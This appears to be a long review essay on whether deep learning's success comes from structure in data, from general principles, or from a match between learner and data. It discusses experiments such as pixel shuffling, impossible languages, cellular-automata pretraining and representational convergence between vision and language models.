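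They start from a table that records, for each pair of words, how much more often the two occur near each other than chance would predict. For months, the entry depends almost entirely on the interval. January and February go together about as often as November and December. Each row of the table is then the row above shifted by one place, and the components of any such table are waves. The slowest wave comes as a cosine and a sine, which place month m at the point

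(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

The months lie in order on a circle, 30 degrees apart. Years don't wrap around, so the same calculation gives an open curve for them. For places on a map, it gives waves in two directions. Faster waves add ripples, which researchers had already noticed in language models.

The proof covers word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word a list of numbers and adjust the lists until their products approximate the table. These models have no depth and build no hierarchy, yet they produce the circle. Karkada and colleagues found the same shapes in large language models but didn't prove that such models must have them. A language model can also use context, which a fixed list of numbers per word can't reflect. When the context makes clear that "May" means the month, the months form a better circle in each successive layer.

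The circle depends on compression by the learner as well as redundancy in the text. Karkada and colleagues deleted every entry in the table that paired two months, and the circle survived. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, and their links to the months were enough to restore the order. The model had only 1,000 numbers per word for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, so it had to keep the strongest patterns, including the seasons, and drop the rest. A model with 25,000 numbers per word could have copied the table, deletions included.

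*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to any symmetry, meaning any set of changes that leaves the table the same. In Bach's 371 chorales, shifting all the chords up or down, or exchanging major and minor chords in a particular way, barely changes which chords occur together. This symmetry accounts for 82% of the variation in the table. Storan and colleagues used it to predict the arrangement of the 24 major and minor chords, including the circle of fifths. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

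For stars and other objects in the sky, the relevant symmetry is rotation, and the theory predicts patterns called spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found them in five of the seven language models they examined. Positions estimated from word counts in just four old astronomy books (131,000 tokens) also roughly matched the objects' true positions, with an average similarity of 0.55. Storan and colleagues suggest that language models obey the same rule as word embeddings, but do not claim to have shown it.

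These derivations weaken one argument for principles of intelligence. If many different models represent the months as a circle, that needn't mean they share a deep method, since anything that summarizes the same table will produce the circle. The derivations explain much less about what the models then do with the circle, such as working out which month comes five months after November.

### Features that predict but break easily

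If networks learn whatever patterns in the data are predictive, they should learn some that people would never use. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that they do. They started from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a network changes its answer. Most researchers had regarded these as malfunctions.

Ilyas and colleagues added faint patterns to each CIFAR-10 training image until a trained network assigned it to another class chosen at random, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still classified 63% of normal test images correctly, compared with 95% after ordinary training. In a stricter version, the new label was always the next class in the list, so the visible contents of the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong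 answer. The network still got 44% right, when guessing would give 10%. The added patterns must therefore help predict the classes of ordinary photographs, even though tiny changes can erase them.

This is good evidence that networks learn predictive regularities regardless of what people would call the object. It also makes accuracy a poor guide to whether a network has learned anything general, since some of that accuracy comes from signals that fail under changes too small to see. But not every adversarial example has this origin. Preetum Nakkiran soon constructed some that fooled a network, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the true classes, so part of the fragility comes from a flaw in the learner.

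In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues questioned how far the useful patterns belong to the data. They tested brittle features on networks that had learned in ways other than classification, for example by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The brittle features that had helped classifiers were of little use to these networks, while robust features remained useful. Both kinds are present in the same photographs, so whether a pattern counts as predictive depends partly on what the learner is trying to predict.

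### The same data with different learners

Small distortions of photographs show most clearly how much depends on the learner. A picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog after being stretched slightly in one place and squeezed in another. This stability is a fact about images and the labels people give them, and in principle it could greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. According to results that Favero reviews, building a symmetry into a method reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of up to the number of transformations involved. Sliding a whole 224-by-224 image allows 50,176 positions, which is a modest gain compared with the trillions of missing examples in the usual estimate for ImageNet. Local distortions are far more numerous. If 49 regions of a picture can each move independently to one of nine positions, there are about 6 × 10^46 combinations.

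Petrini measured whether networks take advantage of this regularity. Image classification networks that responded least to small distortions tended to be the most accurate. Convolutional networks became less sensitive to distortions as they trained, while fully connected networks trained on the same pictures became more sensitive. A kernel method that learned no features could do better than the fully connected networks.

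Facts about the data can't fully account for deep learning's success, because they don't explain why one learner succeeds where another fails on the same examples. That difference is a large part of what made deep learning remarkable. The data can still explain why one task is easier than another for a given learner, and often by how much.

The word "only" also suggests that facts about the data are accidental, but some of them hold much more widely than others. The brittle patterns in CIFAR-10 may be peculiar to that dataset. The circle of months reflects a calendar that people devised, and Zipf's law describes human language. The 1/f² spectrum appears across natural scenes. Locality is more widespread still, appearing in sounds, text and, if Lin and colleagues are right about physical laws, most of what any creature could observe. A preference for local structure is therefore close to a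 principle of intelligence, even though that structure could have been different.

The calculation by Cagnetta and colleagues contains both kinds of claim. The values of β and γ are facts about a particular set of stories or encyclopedia articles. But any learner that has to find correlations in a limited sample must distinguish real ones from chance ones of size 1/√P. That part of the argument would hold for text in any language, and for data that aren't text.

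## Experiments that change the data or the learner

Measurements of one dataset can't show what would have happened with other data. To find out, researchers have to change either the data or the learner while keeping the other fixed.

If deep learning succeeds because of a regularity in the data, any flexible learner should succeed while that regularity is present and fail once it is removed. If it succeeds because of a principle, learners that follow the principle should do well on very different kinds of data, and should outperform learners that lack it on almost all of them. Match predicts that the effect of changing the data depends on the learner, so the same change can hurt one learner and spare another. Random labels ruin generalization for every learner, so they show that structure is necessary but not which bias fits it.

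### Shuffling the pixels

One simple experiment applies the same random rearrangement of pixels to every training and test image. The images then look like static to a person, but no information is lost, because anyone who knows the rearrangement can undo it.

A fully connected network does as well on the shuffled pictures as on the originals, and one can prove this without training anything. Each unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum of all the pixels. If W is the table of first-layer weights and P is the rearrangement, then

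W(Px) = (WP)x

A network with weights W on shuffled pictures therefore behaves exactly like one with weights WP on the originals, where WP is W with its columns reordered. Standard training draws these starting weights independently from one distribution, so W and WP are equally likely starting points. Gradient descent keeps the two networks equivalent, because the update to a pixel's weight doesn't depend on the pixel's position in the list. Shuffling therefore can't change the average accuracy over random starts. The fully connected network that scored 52.39% on CIFAR-10 should also score about 52% on a shuffled CIFAR-10.

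The proof fails for a convolutional network because its first-layer units take in only small patches and share their filters across positions, so no reordering of its weights can make up for the shuffle. Each of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture has at most eight immediate neighbours, and the chance that a pixel next to it after the shuffle is one of those eight is below 1%. The patches now contain unrelated pixels, and there is no reason to expect a filter that is useful in one place to be useful in another. The convolutional network therefore loses the basis of the 33-percentage-point advantage it had on the original pictures.

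This is the clearest case of a match between learner and data. The same change to the data removes one learner's advantage and provably makes no difference to the other, a fully connected network. A fully connected network can learn from correlations that two pixels belong together, but its design doesn't favour neighbouring pixels.

A standard vision transformer lies between the two. It cuts a picture into square patches, applies the same table of weights to each patch and adds a learned marker for the patch's position. By the same argument, rearranging the patches, or rearranging the pixels inside every patch in the same way, doesn't affect this network. Moving pixels between patches or rearranging the pixels differently in each patch impairs it.

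### Impossible languages

The linguist Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn impossible languages, which no human could acquire, as easily as real ones, and so reveal nothing about human language. *Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this by altering English. The researchers reversed sentences, shuffled the words by a fixed rule for each sentence length, shuffled them within small windows, or moved verb endings four words later. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on each version.

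Most of these changes are reversible, like the pixel shuffle. An ideal predictor would need no more bits for the altered text than for English, so any extra difficulty comes from the learner. The exception shuffles the words within each sentence at random. A sentence of ten different words has 3,628,800 possible orders, so random shuffling can add as many as 22 bits that no learner could predict.

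The usual score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Throughout training, ordinary English had a lower perplexity than any shuffled version. Shuffling within windows of three tokens raised perplexity only a little, shuffling whole sentences by a fixed rule raised it more, and random shuffling raised it the most. Reversal and displaced verb endings made only small differences. Kallini and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, meaning it learns best when the words that help predict each other are close together.

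Later studies differ on how general the preference is. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 languages and found that the real version was easier than all its altered versions in every language except Italian. But real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder than English shuffled in windows of three. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. The real language was easier in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give.

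The conflict is smaller when each kind of change is considered separately. In the study by Ziv and colleagues, swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder to learn, while full reversal made seven of them slightly easier. Reversal leaves related words as close together as before, so it should barely affect a learner with a bias towards locality. This explanation doesn't fit a result in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which reports that reversed English had a loss 26% higher than normal English, while a negation rule based on odd and even counts made almost no difference.

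Critics also dispute what the altered languages test. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), by Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell, argues that the hard ones are merely more complex or more random. Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that the experiments never compare a counting rule with a rule based on phrases. The rule in the control version, which puts the marker directly after the verb, can also be stated without mentioning phrases. People may not find all such languages hard, either. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) points to a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

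McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, isolated locality by using artificial languages with six symbols. They generated several independent strands of symbols and either joined them end to end or interleaved them one symbol at a time. In an interleaved language with k + 1 strands, the last k symbols reveal nothing about the next one:

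I(next symbol; last n symbols) = 0 for every n ≤ k

The joined and interleaved versions contain the same symbols and are equally predictable in principle. For every k from 1 to 8, GPT-2 came within 1% of the lowest possible loss on both. But it learned the interleaved versions more slowly, and the delay grew with k. DeBERTa, which fills in hidden symbols using the text on both sides, learned one version as easily as the other. The bias may therefore come from predicting text in order rather than from transformers in general.

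Larger models seem less sensitive to the changes. The table shows how much each change raised perplexity relative to ordinary English in *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing part of the sentence | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
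| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely more on meaning than on grammar. But the two larger models had already trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text, so they only had to learn how the new version differed. The table can't show whether a large model would learn shuffled English equally well if it trained on it from the start.

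These experiments are evidence against the claim that language models learn all equally predictable languages equally easily. They support the view that the models suit language because it has local structure and they learn local patterns quickly. As *You Can't Fight in Here!* argues, this bias toward local patterns may be useful for many other tasks, so it could still be part of a broader principle.

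### Automata before text

If language models succeed only because text records human thought, training on data without human thought should not help them. Several groups have tested this by training models on the output of simple programs before training them on text.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, generated training sequences from grids of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A small network with random weights sets each cell's next state from the three-by-three block around it. Each sequence uses a new random network, so the language model must infer a new rule from the sequence itself. Lee and colleagues kept only sequences that a standard compression program could not shrink to less than half their size, because simpler ones offered less to learn.

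Starting with 164 million tokens from these automata lowered the final perplexity on web text, code and mathematics by roughly 4 to 6% in the main experiments. A 6% reduction is only about 0.09 bits per token, but models trained without the automata needed up to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same perplexity. More surprisingly, the automata helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The gains on reasoning tests were smaller. On grade-school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

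Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, used even simpler material, such as sorting lists, removing duplicates and matching brackets. Models trained on this material first reached their usual loss with 55% of the normal amount of English text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. Training small transformers on brackets also raised their accuracy at looking up one item among 30 pairs from 10% to 98%. When the researchers shuffled the symbols within each training sequence, the benefit on such test tasks disappeared.

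One explanation is that text, code and automata all require some of the same operations. Lee and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the attention layers. Some attention units find an earlier match for the current item, which is the first half of the match-and-copy mechanism behind in-context learning. Models trained on the automata had 22 times as many of these units as untrained models. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites similar transfer between other domains, from formal languages to images and from music to language.

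Other results limit how much this proves. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) tried several kinds of non-linguistic data and found that none was as useful as more natural text. Even random numbers helped slightly, which suggests that part of the gain comes from better-adjusted starting weights. However, Lee and colleagues found that training on automata beat a method that only adjusts the statistics of those weights. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that synthetic data can help when there is little natural text, but that mixing it in throughout training did not significantly improve performance on text. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes the usual benefit as greater efficiency. Lee and colleagues found that the advantage lasted through 98 billion tokens of text, but leading models train on trillions.

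The results favour a modest version of the principle answer, in which some learned operations are useful far beyond the data that produced them. They also fit the view that success depends on a match between the learner and the data, since the best cellular automata for code were simpler than the best ones for web text, and code is also easier to compress. Models still need text to learn facts such as the capital of Texas, because the automata don't contain them.

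The experiments also make it harder to separate the data from the learner. The automata are data in the first phase, but they affect the second phase only through the starting weights, which are part of the learner's bias.

### AlphaZero and knowledge from rules

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without examples of human play. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before every move, a search program explores hundreds of possible continuations, using the network to decide which to follow and how good the resulting positions are. The search produces improved move probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends with a result z, and then adjusts the weights to reduce

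(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. In chess, AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours on thousands of specialized processors. It overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after four hours.

AlphaZero learned chess from games it generated itself, so its knowledge can't have come from records of human play, even though people invented chess and designed the network and the search. It didn't need data from nature either. CompressARC also learned without a large collection of examples, but it learned from a puzzle that people had written. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can find that move just by reading the rules. AlphaZero gained its knowledge by computing some of the rules' consequences.

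That is strong evidence against crediting all of deep learning's success to recorded thought, but weaker evidence for a universal principle, because chess has regularities of its own. For example, a player with an extra queen usually wins, so a network can judge most positions without following every continuation. If the winner instead depended on an encrypted function of the final position, the rules could still be short, but self-play would give the network nothing useful to learn.

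Standard information theory does not easily describe what AlphaZero gained from training. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a short program can specify both the game and the training procedure. The trained network therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, even though its weights fill megabytes, and by that measure training created almost no information.

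### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose to measure only what an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. Among all the programs that run within a time limit T, they look for the one that minimizes

length of the program + expected bits to code the data using its predictions

The epiplexity of the data is the length of this best program. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. A file of randomly generated passwords has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a file that repeats one line has little of either. Encrypted data also counts as random, unless the observer has the key.

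Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 10 to 4 bits per token over the first million tokens and then stays there. The region is a triangle with an area of ½ × 6 × 1,000,000, or 3 million bits. Passwords give almost no area because the loss barely falls, and a repeated line gives little because the loss falls almost at once. The researchers vary the network's size and the length of training to find the shortest total description.

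The same subtraction gave the regret in the earlier experiments on compressing networks, where a low value was good because it meant that a network had learned a fixed dataset quickly. Here, a high value means that a dataset contains more to learn. The area doesn't give a strict bound on the length of a program, so Finzi and colleagues also use a slower method that produces an actual code. A student network learns from examples generated by a teacher network, and the code records which examples they were. Estimates from the area are typically several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

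Simple automata show how computation can create structure. Finzi and colleagues used a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and a rule that sets each cell's next state based only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. Networks received a random row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They learned rule 15 almost immediately and made no progress on rule 30. They improved steadily on rule 54, for which the estimated epiplexity was high.

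Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide. A network without enough computing time to simulate all 48 steps can still improve by learning how these patterns behave, although that behavior requires a longer description than the rule does. Finzi and colleagues also trained networks that could work through the intermediate rows. Above a certain amount of computation, these networks suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to simulate the rule directly, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The structure in the data therefore depends on how much the observer can compute. Similarly, a chess player with unlimited time would need only the rules, not the knowledge that AlphaZero learned.

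The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games written in two ways, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first made the moves harder to predict and raised epiplexity. After further training, the two groups were equally good at chess puzzles, but the models trained with the board first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

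The comparison of text with images is the most relevant to the data answer. Given equal computation, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games, and a large set of small photographs had the lowest. The photographs contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was unpredictable detail in the pixels. In estimates based on published scaling laws, language also had the highest epiplexity for datasets of a trillion tokens. Finzi and colleagues think this helps explain why training on text transfers to many other tasks, while training on images usually doesn't.

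If so, part of the success of language models is a fact about text, which contains an unusual amount of structure that a feasible learner can extract. But the ranking also depends on the learner and the format. The estimates all come from neural networks, and a network better suited to photographs might find more structure in them. Recoding the images into more abstract tokens raised their epiplexity significantly. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't show whether the structure is useful for a given task. Epiplexity is defined relative to an observer, so it quantifies the match between the data and the learner.

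### Convolutions, transformers and plain networks

Training different architectures on the same photographs shows how much a built-in bias helps. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures and found them a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After training on about 300 million pictures, the transformers were more accurate.

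With enough data and computation, however, the choice between convolutional networks and the more flexible vision transformers made little difference. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about four billion images. After further training on ImageNet, the best one reached 90.4% accuracy, and the networks matched vision transformers that had used comparable amounts of computation.

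Plain multilayer networks also improve with scale, but not as much. Gregor Bachmann and colleagues reported in 2023 that such networks, after training on millions of photographs, reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far higher than the earlier fully connected network. On ImageNet, with corrected labels, they reached only about 58%. Part of the improvement came from training on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, from which a network learns some of what is built into a convolutional network.

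These findings favour the match answer when data are scarce, because a learner whose bias fits photographs then needs far fewer examples. They favour the data answer when data are abundant, because quite different learners then end up with nearly the same results. A defender of principles can reply that convolutional networks and transformers still have much in common, including many layers and weights shared across positions. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) likewise takes the wide success of transformers as a sign that their bias suits much real-world data.

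### Taking apart the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A 2025 comparison tested the effect of hierarchy in a model's design. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, by Guan Wang and colleagues, has two modules inspired by the brain, a slow one meant for abstract planning and a fast one meant for detailed computation. With only 27 million weights and no pretraining on text, it solved about 40% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and many readers attributed this result to the hierarchy.

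The ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, measured a score of 32% on puzzles that the developers had not seen, then tested what produced it. They replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size and left the rest of the system unchanged. The score fell by at most about five percentage points, or 20 puzzles out of 400, even though nobody had tuned the settings for the transformer.

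The model also feeds its output back in and revises it several times, which mattered much more. Going from no revisions to one raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. When the team trained the model only on the example pairs that came with the evaluation puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version. So most of its ability came from practice on the puzzles it had to solve, not from general skills learned elsewhere.

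The Tiny Recursive Model supports this analysis. Chollet and colleagues describe it as building on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model but using a single network, which revises its answer up to 16 times. It scored higher than the earlier model on ARC-AGI-1 without the two-level design.

So the built-in hierarchy contributed little. Composition may still matter, because running the same small network many times amounts to a deep computation that reuses one part. Repeated revision is a better candidate for a principle than separate fast and slow modules, though these results come from one kind of puzzle.

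## Whether networks and brains arrive at the same representations

Two learners can score equally well and still work differently inside, so researchers also compare their representations. If learners with different designs and training end up with the same representations, the cause is probably something they have in common rather than chance. Biologists reason the same way about octopuses and vertebrates, which independently evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. They explain the similarity by the physics of light, which is the same for both.

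### Possible causes of agreement

For neural networks, the common cause is harder to identify. It could be the structure of the world, since dogs resemble wolves more than they resemble buses, whether a network learns about them from pictures or text. It could be shared training data or architecture, since large models learn from overlapping parts of the internet and most of them are transformers. Or it could be a principle of intelligence, if there is one best way to organize information and every capable system finds it.

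Similar representations can have simple causes. Trained networks and cells in the visual cortex both respond to edges, but so do the patterns that Olshausen and Field's one-layer program learned. Language models and simple word embeddings both arrange the months in a circle, and both summarize the same word counts. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models trained on text, images and brain signals share a structure, but doubt that this structure reveals a fundamental level of reality. It might come from the algorithms that turn data into lists of numbers, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where people produced all the data.

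Agreement is therefore more informative when the learners have less in common. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that two strong models trained on the same data may agree only because both have learned the quirks of that dataset. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that they have learned about the world itself, and agreement between a vision model and a language model is better still.

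### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of this kind. It proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and models recover more of the reality behind them as they improve.

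Huh and colleagues support this with a proof about a simplified world, which consists of a series of separate events. A learner sees pairs of observations and must tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Apart from a constant, the best solution makes the similarity of two observations equal to

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of moments, and both occur in 0.5%. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.01% of moments. They coincide 50 times as often as that, so their similarity, the natural logarithm of this ratio, is about 3.9. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences. A learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only sentences then arrive at the same similarities.

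This is the same kind of quantity that Karkada and colleagues used to explain the circle of months. In the proof, the agreement comes from how events occur together and a training objective that captures this, so the result fits the match answer better than it fits a principle about minds in general. Huh and colleagues also suggest causes on the learner's side: larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, a simplicity bias leads them to the same one among the many that would work, and training on more tasks reduces the number that would work.

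The proof depends on a one-to-one link between events, pictures and sentences, which real data don't have. A sentence can't convey everything about watching a total eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the information that pictures and sentences share to limit how closely their representations agree.

They also report evidence from trained models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations of the captions agreed with the vision models' representations of the pictures.

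### Counting shared neighbours

There is no direct way to compare activity in two networks, because the fifth unit in one has no special connection with the fifth unit in the other. Researchers instead compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues used the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item, they find its k nearest neighbours in each network's representations and count how many appear in both lists:

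score = average over all items of (shared neighbours ÷ k)

Here is an invented example with five captioned pictures and k = 2.

| Item | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, sofa | 1/2 |
| wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2/2 |
| cat | dog, wolf | dog, sofa | 1/2 |
| sofa | car, cat | cat, dog | 1/2 |
| car | sofa, wolf | sofa, dog | 1/2 |

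The score is 3/5, or 0.6. Two unrelated networks would average k/(n − 1) = 2/4 = 0.5, where n is the number of items, so these two agree only slightly more than they would by chance.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and k = 10, which makes the chance score about 0.01. The highest agreement in their main comparison was 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours. That score is far above chance but far below the maximum of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

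Other measures compare all the similarities at once. The most common is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For each network, one makes a table of the similarities between every pair of inputs and adjusts it so that every row and column averages zero. If A and B are the two adjusted tables,

CKA = Σ A_ij B_ij / √(Σ A_ij² × Σ B_ij²)

CKA is 1 if the tables are the same except for their overall scale. It is a global measure because distant pairs count as well as close ones, whereas the neighbour score is local.

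### Correcting for width and depth

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can look more alike even when there is no real relationship between them. One reason is width, the number of units in a layer. With enough units and a limited number of inputs, two unrelated tables of similarities will partly match by chance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the chance level of CKA, which is the effective number of dimensions in the two representations divided by one less than the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is about 0.1 if both networks use 100 dimensions and about 0.5 if they use 500. The chance level of the neighbour score doesn't depend on width.

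Depth also inflates the scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers should correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 scores, and even if all of them were due to chance, the highest would be higher than a typical one.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. They repeated the procedure on the shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and set the zero point near the top of the resulting scores. If the original score is 0.5 and the new zero point is 0.4, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

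After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local relationships (which inputs are close to which), but found little evidence that they converge on an overall geometry. They describe this as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, since a shared geometry would imply shared neighbours but not the other way round.

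Shi and colleagues reply that the correction itself may have removed the global trend. The layers with the highest accidental scores tend to be those with the most effective dimensions, and they need not be the layers that match best when the captions are in the right order. The correction can therefore greatly lower a large model's score because of layers that did not produce that score. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its original direction. Shi and colleagues regard global convergence as an open question.

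*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global is the wrong one. The neighbour score ignores exact distances while CKA depends on them, so the two measures differ in more than scale. For each model, the team linked all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, then checked which links two models shared. This overlap also grew with model size after Gröger's correction. When the lengths of the shared links had to match closely as well, only about 6% of the agreement was left.

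However, such a network always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of those that vision and language models share, so this measure mostly repeats the local one. The dispute over global structure is unresolved, but the studies support the weaker claim that vision and language models are much more alike in which things they place close together than in how close they place them.

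### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

The neighbour score can also overstate how similar two models are when the collection is small. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may include anything with wheels, because nothing closer is available. Two models can then share neighbours even if they represent the details of cars differently. Among millions of pictures, the nearest neighbours in the vision model may be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model may be captions about the same make of car.

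In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by enlarging the collection of pictures and captions. With k = 10 nearest neighbours, the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 pictures. That is still far above chance, which is below one in a million. But they argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so beating chance isn't enough to show convergence.

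When they kept k at 1% of the collection as it grew, the agreement stayed about the same. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organize the details differently. This would also explain the agreement that remained after Gröger's correction, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%.

Part of the fall is arithmetic, as Shi and colleagues note, because an item's ten nearest neighbours lie much closer to it in a denser collection. But two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when compared with each other on the large collections. Models can therefore agree on fine structure even in large collections, and the disagreement between vision and language models needs another explanation.

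The most obvious explanation is that captions leave out information. A caption that mentions a red car doesn't give the camera angle, so no language model could group the captions by angle. Huh and colleagues had predicted such a limit and found that longer captions improved agreement between language and vision models. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this with descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures, but agreement stopped improving between 100 and 250 words, well below the level between two vision models. Even 500 words may still leave out information that a vision model uses.

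One of their results does not fit well with the idea that the models disagree mainly about detail. When pairs of pictures within a single class were ranked by similarity, vision and language models reached 77–85% of the agreement that vision models had with each other, but the figure was only 51–58% for pairs from the whole collection. If the models agreed about everything except fine distinctions, we would expect agreement to be lower within a class.

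Koepke and colleagues also checked whether language models' agreement with a vision model has kept rising as the language models have improved. Across 55 models, including recent ones, the trend partly continued when they measured ability with tests close to predicting ordinary text. When they used tests of science questions, general knowledge and logic instead, the newer models' agreement seemed to level off, and the old trend line predicted it worse than a simple average would have. They used the same vision model throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both kinds of model improve.

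Phillip Isola, the senior member of the MIT team, told Quanta Magazine that he finds cases of convergence more compelling than cases without it, because science looks for universals. Alexei Efros, a co-author of the study by Koepke and colleagues, replied that the Wikipedia pictures and captions are designed to contain similar information, and that people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Both points are reasonable, but a search for universals also needs tests that could fail, and the larger collections provided one.

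### Untrained networks and shared architecture

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 14 language models 800 reasoning problems and found that training made the models' representations less alike. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models agree because they have learned about the same world. The average CKA between pairs of models fell from 0.864 with random weights to 0.612 after training. Width can inflate plain CKA scores like these, but the neighbour score also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435.

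An untrained network can preserve similarities already present in its input. The 800 problems came from four tests with very different formats, so two untrained networks might both separate short commonsense questions from long arithmetic problems. Training could then make the models differ as each developed its own way of using the text. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Usama and Chang report much higher averages for trained models when they divide the problems by difficulty, with a CKA of 0.897 on problems that most models failed and 0.830 on those that most solved. Mathematics was the exception, as the models were more similar on the problems they solved.

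These results weaken the argument from similarity among language models, but they don't explain the agreement between pictures and text. Two random networks that receive different kinds of input have no shared input format to preserve. Agreement above chance between image and language models therefore has to come from what the pictures and captions have in common and from what the models learned.

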